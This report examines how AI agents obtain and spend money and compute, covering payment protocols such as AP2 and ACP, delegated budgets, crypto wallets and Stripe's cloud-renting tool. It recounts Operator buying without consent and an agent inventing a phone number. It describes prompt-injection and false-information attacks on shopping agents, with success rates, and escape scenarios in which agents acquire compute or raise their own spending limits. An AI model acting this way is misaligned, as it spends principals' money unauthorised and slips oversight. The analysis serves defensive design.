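# Money, Payment Tools and Rented Compute as Starting Resources for AI Systems

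## What it means for an AI system to have money

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it carry out many steps by itself, such as searching the web, running code and filling in forms. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents can now pay for things. According to GLEIF (2026), the foundation that manages a worldwide register of identifiers for legal entities, payment networks, technology companies and banks are building systems that let an agent find a service, negotiate access and pay with less and less human involvement. Some developers give an agent its own cryptocurrency, which it can use to rent the computers it runs on.

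Money is part of an agent's resource profile, which is the money, computing power (compute), access and help it starts with. Compute differs from the other resources because an AI model can do nothing without it. Running a trained model to produce output, which engineers call inference, costs money every time. An agent that can pay for its own inference therefore starts in a different position from one that relies on somebody else, who could stop paying.

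### Means as well as skills

Security analysts describe an attacker's resources as well as its skills, because one doesn't determine the other. OASIS's *Identifying a threat actor profile*, a worked example for a standard format in which security teams share information about attackers, has a separate field for each. The example rates an invented gang of card thieves "expert" for sophistication and "organization" for resource level, meaning it is large and well funded. A lone hacker with the same skills would also rate as an expert but would have far fewer resources.

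RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets for five levels of attacker to work out how AI companies could protect their technical know-how. The lowest level is one person with limited expertise, a few days and up to $1,000. The second is a capable professional working alone for several weeks with $10,000. The third is ten experienced people working for months with $1 million, the fourth is a hundred people working for a year with $10 million, and the highest is a thousand people working for years with up to $1 billion. Each level also assumes more people, expertise and infrastructure than the one below, so $10 million alone would not give a hobbyist the capabilities of an intelligence service. The $1 million level also includes disgruntled employees because they have inside access, although they have much less money and skill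 than a criminal syndicate.

Attackers can also do without cash. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a catalogue of attackers' techniques with a category for preparations, such as renting servers, registering domain names and opening cloud accounts, or stealing existing ones. Some providers' free trials also let attackers work at little or no cost.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew up this kind of profile for an AI system operating outside human control, a case they treat as hypothetical. They warn that the vocabulary can suggest human intentions in software, and they use it only for its structure.

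An agent that runs out of money for inference stops unless it finds compute some other way, whereas a human crew without money can still think and type. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce more than 5 million output tokens (the word fragments that models write in) a day, at a cost of about $75. At that rate, RAND's amateur budget of $1,000 lasts thirteen days, and the lone professional's $10,000 lasts a little over four months. The real bill would be higher, because the estimate leaves out the text the agent reads, which providers also charge for, and any servers it rents.

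An agent can also put extra money to use more easily than a criminal group, which has to find, hire and trust new people. The agent can immediately buy more inference, either to run more copies or to let one copy reason for longer. Bollinger and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an agent with more resources becomes more capable. The loop is financially sustainable only if the additional work earns more than it costs. The paper doesn't measure whether it does, and it notes that the literature on agents' financial abilities is limited.

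The two scenarios differ in where the resources come from. In one, an agent escapes its developer and has to acquire compute, which it might pay for with rewards for reporting software flaws. In the other, an institution gives an agent wide access and covers all its costs, and the danger is what the agent does with the resources it already has. Even the escaped agent might never pay for anything. It could break into somebody's servers or disguise what it is doing with compute it already uses, so an agent's cash balance alone is a poor guide to what it can do.

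### Affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes an AI system's affordances from its permissions. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings that it can use to affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to take particular actions through its affordances. In the report's example, a system may be able to access a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish any. It may also have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use the permission.

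Affordances and permissions are separate for money, too. An agent that can open its principal's banking page has an affordance, but it may not have permission to send a payment. If the principal tells the agent to spend up to $50 but gives it no card, it has a permission that it cannot use. Stix and colleagues also give the example of creating cloud accounts and managing their credentials, an affordance with which a system can allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

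The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses a similar scheme. It considers how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI system has, and what permissions it holds. "Access" largely overlaps with affordances and includes cloud computing. The permissions listed include "initiating financial transactions" and "opening accounts online", as well as running code and communicating with other systems. The two financial permissions are most useful together. An agent that can pay but cannot open accounts is limited to sellers that don't require an account or where its principal already has one, while an agent that can do both can become a new customer of almost any seller that doesn't check its identity.

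A limit on what an agent may buy can be a rule the agent has learned or a barrier it cannot pass. Stix and colleagues recount how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases, but it bought the item without permission, and evidently nothing outside the model blocked the payment. Stix and colleagues class the incident as a "deviation", a small harm that is easy to contain, and not as a loss of control. It is still a good reason to put a barrier outside the model. The IMF's *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (2026) recommends keeping authorisation and final settlement deterministic, so that fixed rules decide whether a payment goes through even when a model with variable output has prepared it.

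Stix and colleagues advise policymakers and other decision-makers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, and then to cut permissions to the minimum the task needs. The list of possible actions is manageable for a tool that sends email, but much longer for money, which can buy anything for sale. A useful spending limit therefore has to specify an amount, a seller or a period.

### The parts of a payment

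A payment has five parts, and a different party can perform each of them.

A bank holds the money in an ordinary account and moves it on the customer's instruction. Cryptocurrency is recorded at an address on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone who has the address's private key, a secret number, can move the funds. A wallet is software that holds such keys and signs transfers with them. Agents that pay in cryptocurrency commonly use stablecoins, mainly USDC. A stablecoin is a coin with a fixed target value, usually one US dollar.

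Whoever has the private key or the account credentials has custody of the money and can therefore move or freeze it. An agent "with a wallet" does not always have custody. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) separates the agent from the signer, which may be a hardware device or a separate service. The agent proposes a transfer, and the signer can refuse it.

Somebody authorises a payment by deciding that it may go ahead and expressing that decision in a form a bank or network can check, such as a PIN, a tap in a banking app or a digital signature. A principal can also authorise payments in advance. A payment token is a substitute for a card number that works only within set conditions, for instance at one shop and up to $50. Some shopping systems add a mandate, a signed record of what the principal has authorised the agent to buy. A weak point of advance approval is the gap between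 what users believe they approved and what the agent proposes, which *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* lists among the places where security incidents cluster.

Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and many cloud providers verify a customer's legal identity, usually when the customer opens an account. This check is called "know your customer", or KYC. An AI agent has no passport or company registration, so a person or firm passes the check on its behalf. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, raises the question of whether a central body should require agents to carry their own identities.

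Settlement is the completed transfer of money from payer to recipient. A shop that takes cards gets approval within seconds but often waits a day or more for the money. A stablecoin transfer typically settles within seconds or minutes.

The last part is the power to reverse payments or freeze funds. A cardholder can dispute a charge, and a bank can block a card or an account. No bank can undo a completed blockchain transfer, although the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the coins at a given address.

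### One hour of server time

Suppose an agent needs to rent a server for one hour, which costs two dollars. The table shows who performs each part of the purchase under three arrangements.

| Part of the payment | The agent must ask | The agent has a delegated budget | The agent holds its own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the funds | The person's bank | The person's bank or a payment company | The agent's wallet |
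| Authorising | The person, for this purchase | The person sets a limit in advance; the agent decides within it | The agent, by signing the transfer |
| Proving identity | The person, to the bank and the cloud provider | The person, once, in advance | Nobody for the wallet; the seller may still ask |
| Settling | Banks and the card network | Banks and the card network | The blockchain |
| Reversing or freezing | The person disputes the charge; the bank blocks the card | The same, and the person can cancel the token | Nobody can reverse; the stablecoin's issuer may freeze |

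An agent that needs a person's approval to spend money can compare prices, choose a machine and fill in the order form, but then it has to wait. If the person is asleep, the job is delayed until morning. The person can also review the order and decline it.

With a delegated budget, the person opens the accounts, passes the identity checks and sets a limit in advance, say twenty dollars a day. When the agent buys an hour of compute, a payment company's software checks the request against the limit and approves it. The person learns of the purchase afterwards, if they look. They can still cancel the arrangement, but this stops only future purchases.

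An agent that holds its own wallet key can transfer money without anyone's approval. The person who put money into the wallet may have nothing more to do, and nobody has to top it up if the agent earns its income from customers. But a cloud company that requires a named customer and a bank card will refuse the agent however much money it has. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models at the time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing. The agent also depends on whoever controls the machine it runs on, who may be able to copy the key and can certainly switch the agent off.

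### What money can and cannot buy

The most direct thing an AI system can buy is inference, which lets it operate for more hours, run more copies of itself or reason longer about a hard problem. It can pay for servers to store files, run programs and possibly run an AI model available for download. It can also buy data, from a single paid web page to a whole database, and hire freelancers to make phone calls, visit buildings or label images.

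How far a sum of money goes depends on the agent as well as on prices. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment by the CRUX project, a collaboration that includes Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It did so for about $1,000, with one human intervention that turned out to be unnecessary. Partway through, the agent reorganised its workflow without prompting and cut its operating costs by a factor of ten. A spending limit based on what a task used to cost can therefore turn out to be generous.

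Money does not supply everything an agent needs. In another instance from the same project, the agent needed a phone number and made one up instead of asking its operators for the real one. The operators discovered this only when they read the logs afterwards. Legal identity is the clearest example of something an agent cannot simply buy. Permission is another, since having money does not authorise an agent to act for anyone. Know-how is harder to classify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen recipe for training a model is valuable only to an actor with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. An actor with money can rent the compute quickly, but assembling a skilled team takes longer. The most capable attackers they describe also rely on infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

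An agent can get around most of these obstacles through other people. For example, it can pay someone to open an account under their own identity, then use the account itself.

### Four questions about any arrangement

Who owns the money an agent spends determines who bears the loss when it buys the wrong thing. American law limits what consumers owe for payments they did not authorise. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) warns that this protection may fail where a consumer has given a card or credentials to somebody else, who then makes payments the consumer did not intend. An agent's principal could therefore bear the loss from its mistaken purchase. GLEIF holds that existing law can allocate responsibility and liability for agents' payments, and that the open problem is how to authorise and supervise agents. *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026),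 from the international law firm Clifford Chance, lists the general lack of a legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an agent. These positions are compatible, because a court can decide who pays for a mistake even where no statute sets out how to give an agent authority.

How useful money is to an AI system depends on what it can buy as well as the amount. A system can do very different things with twenty dollars in USDC than with twenty dollars that work only at one grocery shop, because the grocery money can't be turned into compute.

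The principal, a bank or payment company, a stablecoin's issuer, the seller, or whoever runs the machine on which the agent operates may be able to stop the agent's spending. How quickly they can do so matters because agents may pay often and in small amounts. Bank Underground raises the question of whether payment systems should support more frequent payments of lower value. No person can review a thousand payments of a tenth of a cent one at a time, so only an automatic limit or a general shutdown would work at that pace.

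An AI system may still need a person to open an account, pass an identity check, add funds or confirm each purchase. These tasks give the person different amounts of control. Someone who has to confirm a purchase can refuse it, whereas someone who passed an identity check a year ago may know nothing about the purchase that check makes possible today.

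## Shopping for a person with card tokens and signed mandates

An AI agent's most tightly limited spending is a single, particular purchase on a person's own card. Four systems support this kind of shopping, and none of them gives the agent a balance of its own. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way to record what a person has authorised an agent to buy. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which lets a shopping app give a shop a payment token instead of a card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check which agent is visiting its website, and Mastercard runs a programme called Agent Pay.

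### How AP2 records an approval

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. A merchant sells the product, and a shopping agent finds it and puts the order together. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the person's card details. A payment processor collects the money for the merchant. The fifth is the "trusted surface", a screen where the person sees and approves the terms. No language model may operate this screen. One company can fill several roles, so the maker of a shopping app may run both the agent and the approval screen.

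The person gives approval through two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent is buying. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the card network and the processor, and covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. Because the mandates are separate, the card network doesn't have to see what the agent is buying.

If the person is present, the purchase runs as follows in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

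1. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs the resulting checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent gets a list of the person's payment methods from the credential provider and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface. The person reads them there and approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and creates a payment token for this purchase.
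5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and collects the money.
7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash links these documents. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Both mandates carry the hash of the checkout that the merchant signed, so someone who stole the payment mandate could not use it for another order.

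The card issuer, the bank that gave the person the card, makes the usual final decision to approve or decline the payment. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant or its processor sends the transaction to the issuer and may add a signal that an agent took part. The issuer can ask the person for further proof of identity, for example in their banking app, before deciding. It may also receive the payment mandate, but the credential provider and, if it takes part, the card network are responsible for checking the mandate.

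The person can also leave before the agent has found anything. For an instruction like AP2's example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", the person approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order and include the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its private key and sends both sets. The merchant checks the order against the limits in the open checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks the payment against those in the open payment mandate. Both must run these checks in deterministic code, even if they use a language model for everything else. Either can also return an error that brings the person back to approve the final order.

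AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines limits on the payee, payment method, amount and date. For repeated purchases, it adds a frequency (for example, twelve monthly payments) and a total budget (for example, $1,000). An agent with such a mandate has something close to an allowance. The *Checkout Mandate* adds limits on the shop and the exact products.

AP2 allows either the person or the company that provides the agent to sign an approval. In the first case, the person uses their own signing key. In the second case, the company uses its key, and merchants and wallets trust it to have asked the person first, so a dishonest or badly built platform could sign for purchases that nobody approved.

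### Tokens limited by shop, amount and time

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) puts the limits into the payment token itself. Under its *Delegate payment* specification, a request for a token contains the buyer's card details and an "allowance" with six required fields: reason, maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time. The only reason available so far is "one time", so each token pays for one purchase. The request must also include at least one fraud signal, such as a score for how likely it is that someone is testing stolen card numbers.

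Stripe's version is the shared payment token. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the token is a limited reference to a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account and never reveals the card number. A request in *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* specifies the seller, currency, maximum amount and expiry time. Tokens stolen from a seller in a data breach therefore couldn't be used anywhere else.

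In Stripe's sequence, the buyer gives the agent a payment method, and the agent then asks Stripe for a token, stating which seller will receive it and for how much. These limits protect the buyer from a seller that overcharges, but they protect the buyer from a mistaken agent only if the buyer or ordinary software decides what goes into the request. As written, AP2 is stricter because it requires the limits to pass through a screen that no language model controls.

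The card networks issue their own tokens, which are less restricted. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta, a head of product at Stripe, says that Stripe obtains an "agentic network token" from Mastercard or Visa "scoped to the customer's intent". The agent can use it at any seller that accepts agents' payments from that network. Unlike an ACP token, which automatically limits the agent to one shop, a network token does so only if the recorded intent includes that restriction.

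### Proving which platform an agent comes from

Shops have reason to block automated visitors, since many of them copy prices or test stolen cards, so they need a way to recognise the agents that have come to buy. Websites have traditionally relied on a visitor's internet address and the name its software gives, but Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that a visitor can fake both. Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for websites, proposed Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its requests with a private key. It then worked with Visa and Mastercard to use the system for shopping.

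Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* describe how a merchant checks an agent's request. The agent signs the request. The merchant uses the request's details to reconstruct the text the agent should have signed, then tests the signature with the agent's public key. The test fails if anyone has altered those details on the way. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the merchant or its network provider also looks the agent up in Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent sends up to three kinds of information: whether it is there to browse or buy, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and, optionally, payment details.

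A valid signature identifies the platform but doesn't show that the customer wants the product, because an approved agent signs its requests the same way even when it has misunderstood its instructions. Mastercard's separate tool, Verifiable Intent, records what a customer authorised. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, class it as proof for settling disputes afterwards, and such proof cannot prevent a bad purchase.

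### Shoes for up to $80 from one shop

Suppose a person asks an agent to buy running shoes for up to $80 from one named shop by Friday, and then goes offline. With AP2, the person signs an open payment mandate that lists the shop as the only payee, sets the maximum at $80 and expires on Friday night. An open checkout mandate accompanies it. With ACP, the agent first opens a checkout session at the shop, and the platform then obtains a token with the same shop, amount and deadline. The table shows what should happen when the agent goes beyond its instructions.

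| What the agent tries | AP2 | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from a second shop | The credential provider refuses to issue a token, because the shop is not a permitted payee | The token works only at the first shop |
| Paying $95 | The credential provider refuses; the person can come back and approve the higher price | The price exceeds the token's maximum |
| Paying on Saturday | The mandate has expired | The token has expired |
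| Ordering a second pair from the same shop | The agent must not sign a second order; the credential provider may refuse it | The token works once |
| Buying hiking boots for $80 | The merchant refuses only if the mandate lists the exact products | No field in the token describes the product |

AP2 amounts are in cents, so the mandate should set an $80 maximum as 8,000. The specification's short example gives a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents. A developer who copied that style and wrote 80.00 would limit the agent to 80 cents. That mistake would cost nobody any money, but it shows that the person relies on the software to convert "$80" correctly.

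The second pair shows a more serious gap. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* describes how a manipulated agent could approve several orders under one open mandate. The specification forbids this, but the rule applies to the language model, the non-deterministic part of the shopping agent, which is the part an attacker can manipulate. Credential providers, networks and processors "may" reject overlapping orders but don't have to. If the agent broke the rule and nobody else checked for overlapping orders, two $80 orders would each be within the limit, and the person would pay $160.

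A malicious web page can also cause a loss without breaking any limit. Say the shop has a suitable pair for $60, but the agent reads on the page that the manufacturer has discontinued it and replaced it with a $79 pair. The agent believes this false information and buys the $79 pair. The shop, the price and the date are all permitted, so the payment passes every check and the person spends $19 more than they needed to. In the worst case, they spend the whole $80 on shoes they cannot use. They might return the shoes, but they would have trouble arguing that they never authorised the payment, because the shop has a signed mandate for up to $80.

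The limit on the payee affects who has a reason to do this. A fraudster with no connection to the shop can mislead the agent but cannot collect the money. The shop can profit, and so can a seller that lists its products on the shop's site. Naming the exact pair in the checkout mandate would prevent the switch to another model, though the shop could still raise the price of that pair to $80. The agent would also have little left to do, because the person would already have chosen the shoes.

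### Attacks on AP2

AP2's designers expect agents to be misled because they assume nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for a model in the text it reads. Their specification treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to contain the damage. Three studies published in 2026 tested AP2 or systems built on it.

In the first study, a small one called *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built an AP2 shopping system on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. When they hid instructions in one product's description to rank that product first, the agent did so in all ten trials. It did so in none of ten trials without the instructions. In a second attack, a malicious user claimed to be somebody else, and the agent disclosed another customer's data in two of ten trials. The ranking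 test used a single shopping request and didn't measure how often a person would go on to buy the wrong shoes.

Louck and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026 on the sample code that Google publishes with AP2 version 0.2. They tried three attacks, each through text that a merchant controls, on the small Gemini models that the samples use or will move to:

- An instruction in a product description told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. It did so in 90% of 50 trials. What leaked was a label such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", and no money moved.
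- An instruction told the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price. The signed cart was wrong in 56% of 50 trials.
- A false statement, with no instruction in it, claimed that the cheaper product was unavailable or had a newer replacement. The agent recommended the dearer product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

The researchers improved the wording of their attacks over three rounds, and the first two figures come from the last round. In the first round, the same attacks succeeded in 32% and 14% of trials. The final rates therefore reflect a persistent attacker, which is a reasonable assumption because a merchant can edit its own listings as often as it likes.

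The third attack is the hardest to stop. A model can learn to ignore instructions in a product description, but it cannot ignore facts about stock and still shop competently. The false statement about stock worked on all seventeen Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and larger models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted on it in 41.1% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in only 1.2%, because it checked availability with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or proposed another product. The weakness is therefore not inherent to language models, but shoppers may not know which model their app uses.

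The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the strongest false statement into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the statement from a web page, it followed the statement in all twelve trials. The same page without the statement never changed the assistant's recommendation. The trials were few, and the assistant was recommending products, not paying for them, but agents normally get product information from web pages.

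AP2's limits did stop some of the damage. Louck and colleagues collected bad orders from 27 models and ran AP2's checks on them. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 orders that redirected the money to the attacker. A ceiling equal to the price in the request rejected all 534 orders with an inflated price, in which a $349 product had become $401.35. The ceiling accepted all 597 orders with an unwanted extra item, because their totals had not changed. AP2's limit on exact products should catch an extra item, since the quantities have to match, but the researchers did not run that check here. A ceiling well above the expected price is much less useful, because the shopper who allows $80 for $60 shoes leaves room for a $20 increase.

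The sample agent that buys while the person is absent sets a payee list and a price ceiling. The sample agent that buys with the person present sets neither and relies on the person to notice a bad cart.

An attacker can also tamper with the limits before anyone signs them. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond the Mandate*, on a test system they built. A user asks for one camera at no more than $50. The merchant's catalogue contains a claim that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 with no payee. A second agent is supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but a software update has loosened its instructions and it raises no objection. The approval screen presents the $80 limit as a checkout technicality, and the user accepts it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every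 signature is valid because the user signed a mandate for $80.

As a remedy, Aviv and colleagues propose that the approval screen show the exact maximum, state plainly when no payee is set, and reject any amount above the user's original limit. Merchants could still report a higher price, but they could not use it to raise the limit.

The analysts catalogue 48 threats and rate eight of them "high". The camera attack combines three of the 48. Each rating averages a standard severity score with a score for risks specific to agents, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because nobody has yet seen the attacks in real use. Poisoned shopping information scores (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or 7.2, and the "high" band starts at 7.0. Half a point less for agent-specific risk would have lowered the result to 6.9 and made the threat "medium", so the demonstrations are stronger evidence than the ratings.

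ACP has had less scrutiny of this kind. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covers it together with AP2 and two other protocols, using mathematical models instead of attacks on running systems. It concludes that checking each message separately is not enough, and that the authorisation, the payment and the service have to stay consistent from one stage to the next. With the $80 camera, for example, each step was valid but the final price still contradicted the request.

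### Use in late 2026

These tools are much better documented than they are used. For their evaluation, published in August 2026, Aviv and colleagues could find no complete public deployment of AP2 and had to build one. The protocol is also still changing. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added purchases without the person present. Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups are continuing the specification. Stripe labels its guide to accepting shared payment tokens a "private preview", and American Banker describes agentic commerce as "still in its infancy".

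OpenAI had one of the most prominent consumer products in this area, which let shoppers buy from some merchants without leaving ChatGPT. It narrowed this in-chat checkout in March 2026 and later partnered with Mastercard. The retreat suggests that consumers and shops have not adopted agent checkout as quickly as its promoters hoped. It is weaker evidence about payment tokens, since a shopper can ask a chatbot for advice and then pay on the shop's own site for reasons unrelated to how the payment works.

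Low use also limits what anyone can conclude about safety. The attack rates come from test systems with invented customers and merchants. Nobody yet knows how often real merchants would try these tricks, or how many bad purchases people would notice and return.

### Permission to spend, or an account of its own

Payment companies argue that agents need permissioned funding, meaning limited permission to draw on somebody's existing account, rather than their own accounts. The main reason, given in AP2's documentation, is that payment systems assume a human clicks "buy", and when an agent buys the wrong thing it is unclear whether the user, developer, merchant or card issuer is accountable. With permissioned funding, every payment has an identified customer behind it, the issuer can still decline the payment, and a person can withdraw the permission. A misled agent can lose only what its mandate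 or token allows, while an agent with its own account could lose the whole balance unless somebody had limited that too.

The objection to requiring approval for every purchase is that it makes an agent much less useful. AP2's specification partly supports this, noting that when a person approves the final order, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the whole procedure. The agent still saves the person some searching. But in one of AP2's examples, the agent has to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale, and they may sell out before the person can approve the order.

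Shoppers who are asked for approval too often may also start approving without reading. Louck and colleagues propose asking the shopper whenever an agent picks the more expensive of two suitable products and the shopper has not stated a budget. In their tests, this rule flagged all 68 orders that false statements had corrupted. It also interrupted 16 of 24 honest requests in which the more expensive product was the right choice, because those 16 shoppers had given no budget. The researchers acknowledge that the rule fails if people approve without reading, as the buyer of the $80 camera more or less did.

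Approval in advance answers much of the objection, at least for ordinary shopping. A person can set a budget, a shop and a deadline, then leave the agent to work, and they should lose no more than the budget. The case for giving an agent its own funds is stronger when it makes many tiny payments to sellers that nobody could list beforehand, which is the intended use of the stablecoin protocol x402.

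Mandates and tokens are not restricted to consumer goods. The agent in the example can buy only shoes because the person named a shoe shop. If the person had named a cloud provider, the agent could have spent the same $80 on computing power. Stripe already offers a way for agents to buy cloud services on a person's account.

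## Renting cloud services on a person's account: Stripe and Cloudflare

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe launched a protocol that lets an AI agent become a paying customer of a cloud company on a person's behalf. Coding agents could already build a website, but a person usually had to obtain the hosting account, payment method and access key needed to put it online. An access key is the secret code a program uses to identify itself to a service. In a demonstration by Cloudflare (2026), an agent starts without a Cloudflare account and ends up with an account, a key, a newly bought domain name and a working website at that address.

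The agent rents cloud services through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for developers and agents. The money still comes from a payment method on the person's Stripe account. Unlike a shopping token, which pays for one order, Stripe Projects gives the agent a monthly allowance at each company it signs up with, and many of those companies sell computing.

### How an agent becomes a customer

The protocol has three parts, which Cloudflare calls discovery, authorisation and payment.

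In discovery, the agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services and chooses what suits the person's request, so the person doesn't need to know which companies exist. Stripe instructs agents not to send users to sign up by hand for a service in the catalogue.

Authorisation requires the person to have signed in to Stripe, which vouches for their identity to the provider (the company selling the service). If the person's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one and returns credentials to Stripe's tool, which stores them where the agent can use them. If the person already has an account, they see a login screen and must grant access themselves.

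Stripe attaches a payment token to the agent's request for a paid service. The provider can charge the token for a single purchase, a subscription or metered use.

Any platform whose users sign in can take Stripe's role, which Cloudflare calls the "Orchestrator", by vouching for its users and obtaining accounts and keys for them. Cloudflare attributes the spending limit to Stripe, so another orchestrator could presumably set a different one.

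### What the person still does

A person has to sign in to Stripe, add a payment method and accept the provider's terms of service. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* adds a fourth task, deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the main version. The person no longer visits a sign-up page, enters card details at each provider or copies access keys between screens. According to InfoQ, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud still required a person to create the account at the time of the launch.

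Some providers have additional requirements. For example, Laravel, which hosts web applications, requires a connected account at a code-storage site such as GitHub before it creates an application.

Most of the person's work comes before the agent starts. Stripe advises developers to sign in, connect their providers and add a payment method first, so that browser windows don't interrupt the agent. Stripe's tool also has two settings for scripts and agents, one that accepts a provider's terms without asking and another that answers confirmation questions automatically. A person whose agent uses them may never see the terms.

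### What $100 per provider permits

Stripe's default limit is $100 a month at any one provider. Developers can also set a "global" limit, which Stripe explains is a default for each provider rather than a shared budget, so a global limit of $100 allows $300 of spending at three providers.

Stripe's documentation listed 66 providers in late November 2026. An agent that spent the full default amount at each would cost its principal $6,600 a month. The catalogue had 32 providers in May and 49 in June, so this theoretical maximum more than doubled in about six months without anyone raising a limit. Several providers sell much the same thing, so an agent that reaches its limit at one hosting company can open an account at another. However, no ordinary project needs all 66 providers, and some don't sell anything an agent could usefully buy more of.

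There is no overall cap. Stripe advises setting a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the total budget. For example, someone who wanted to risk no more than $100 across the November catalogue could allow $35 at the one provider they use and $1 at each of the other 65.

Even companies in the catalogue describe the limits differently. Prisma, which sells databases, describes the global limit as a single cap across everything in a project. Kernel, which rents web browsers for agents to control, says the default is "often" $50 and warns that charges above it will fail. Stripe's documentation is the better guide to how Stripe enforces a limit, but a developer who read only Prisma's description would underestimate how much they could be charged.

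The agent may also be able to raise the limit. Agents use the same commands as developers, and Stripe's *projects billing* gives the command for changing the limit. The main documentation explains how to run it without any prompts. Unless the developer blocks that command, or Stripe asks for confirmation in some way it hasn't documented, the limit depends partly on the agent choosing not to raise it.

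The allowance can be spent on hosting, databases, email, phone services, access to AI models and a service that posts paper letters. The agent that invented a phone number while publishing an iPhone app could perhaps have bought a real one this way. An agent can also set up cryptocurrency wallets for the software it is building. Soon (2026) announced this option in *Privy is live in Stripe Projects* on the day of Cloudflare's launch.

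### GPU hours for $100

Graphics processors (GPUs) are the chips that run and train most AI models. At least one company in the catalogue, Daytona, rents them by the second. Daytona's *GPU Sandboxes* suggests using them to run models or fine-tune existing ones (train them further on new data). An agent with a key can request a GPU in a single message. Daytona charges a lower "preemptible" rate for machines it can take back.

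| GPU | On-demand price per hour | Hours for $100 | Preemptible price per hour | Hours for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | $4.54 | 22 | $2.61 | 38 |
| Nvidia H100 | $3.95 | 25 | $2.27 | 44 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | $0.99 | 101 | $0.57 | 175 |

The real number of hours is probably lower. Daytona's *Billing* states that customers also pay for the ordinary processors, memory and disk they reserve. If those charges come on top of the GPU price, an H100 machine with the maximum 16 processor cores, 192 GB of memory and 512 GB of disk costs almost $8 an hour, so $100 lasts less than 13 hours. Daytona gives new customers $200 of free computing, but they can't spend it on GPUs.

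Daytona's prices are near the middle of the market. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the on-demand price of an H100 at about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39. At those rates, $100 buys between 8 and 50 hours. The survey appears on the website of Akash, which rents out H100s itself.

An agent with $100 may still fail to get a GPU. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand machines had sold out across all GPU types in early 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Some companies also restrict new customers. DigitalOcean's *Resource Limits for Teams and Products* allows no GPU machines on its lowest account tier. DigitalOcean isn't in Stripe's catalogue, but the rule shows how a seller can withhold compute from a customer who can pay. E2B is in the catalogue and sells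 computing to agents, but its *Account, billing & limits* rules out GPUs altogether.

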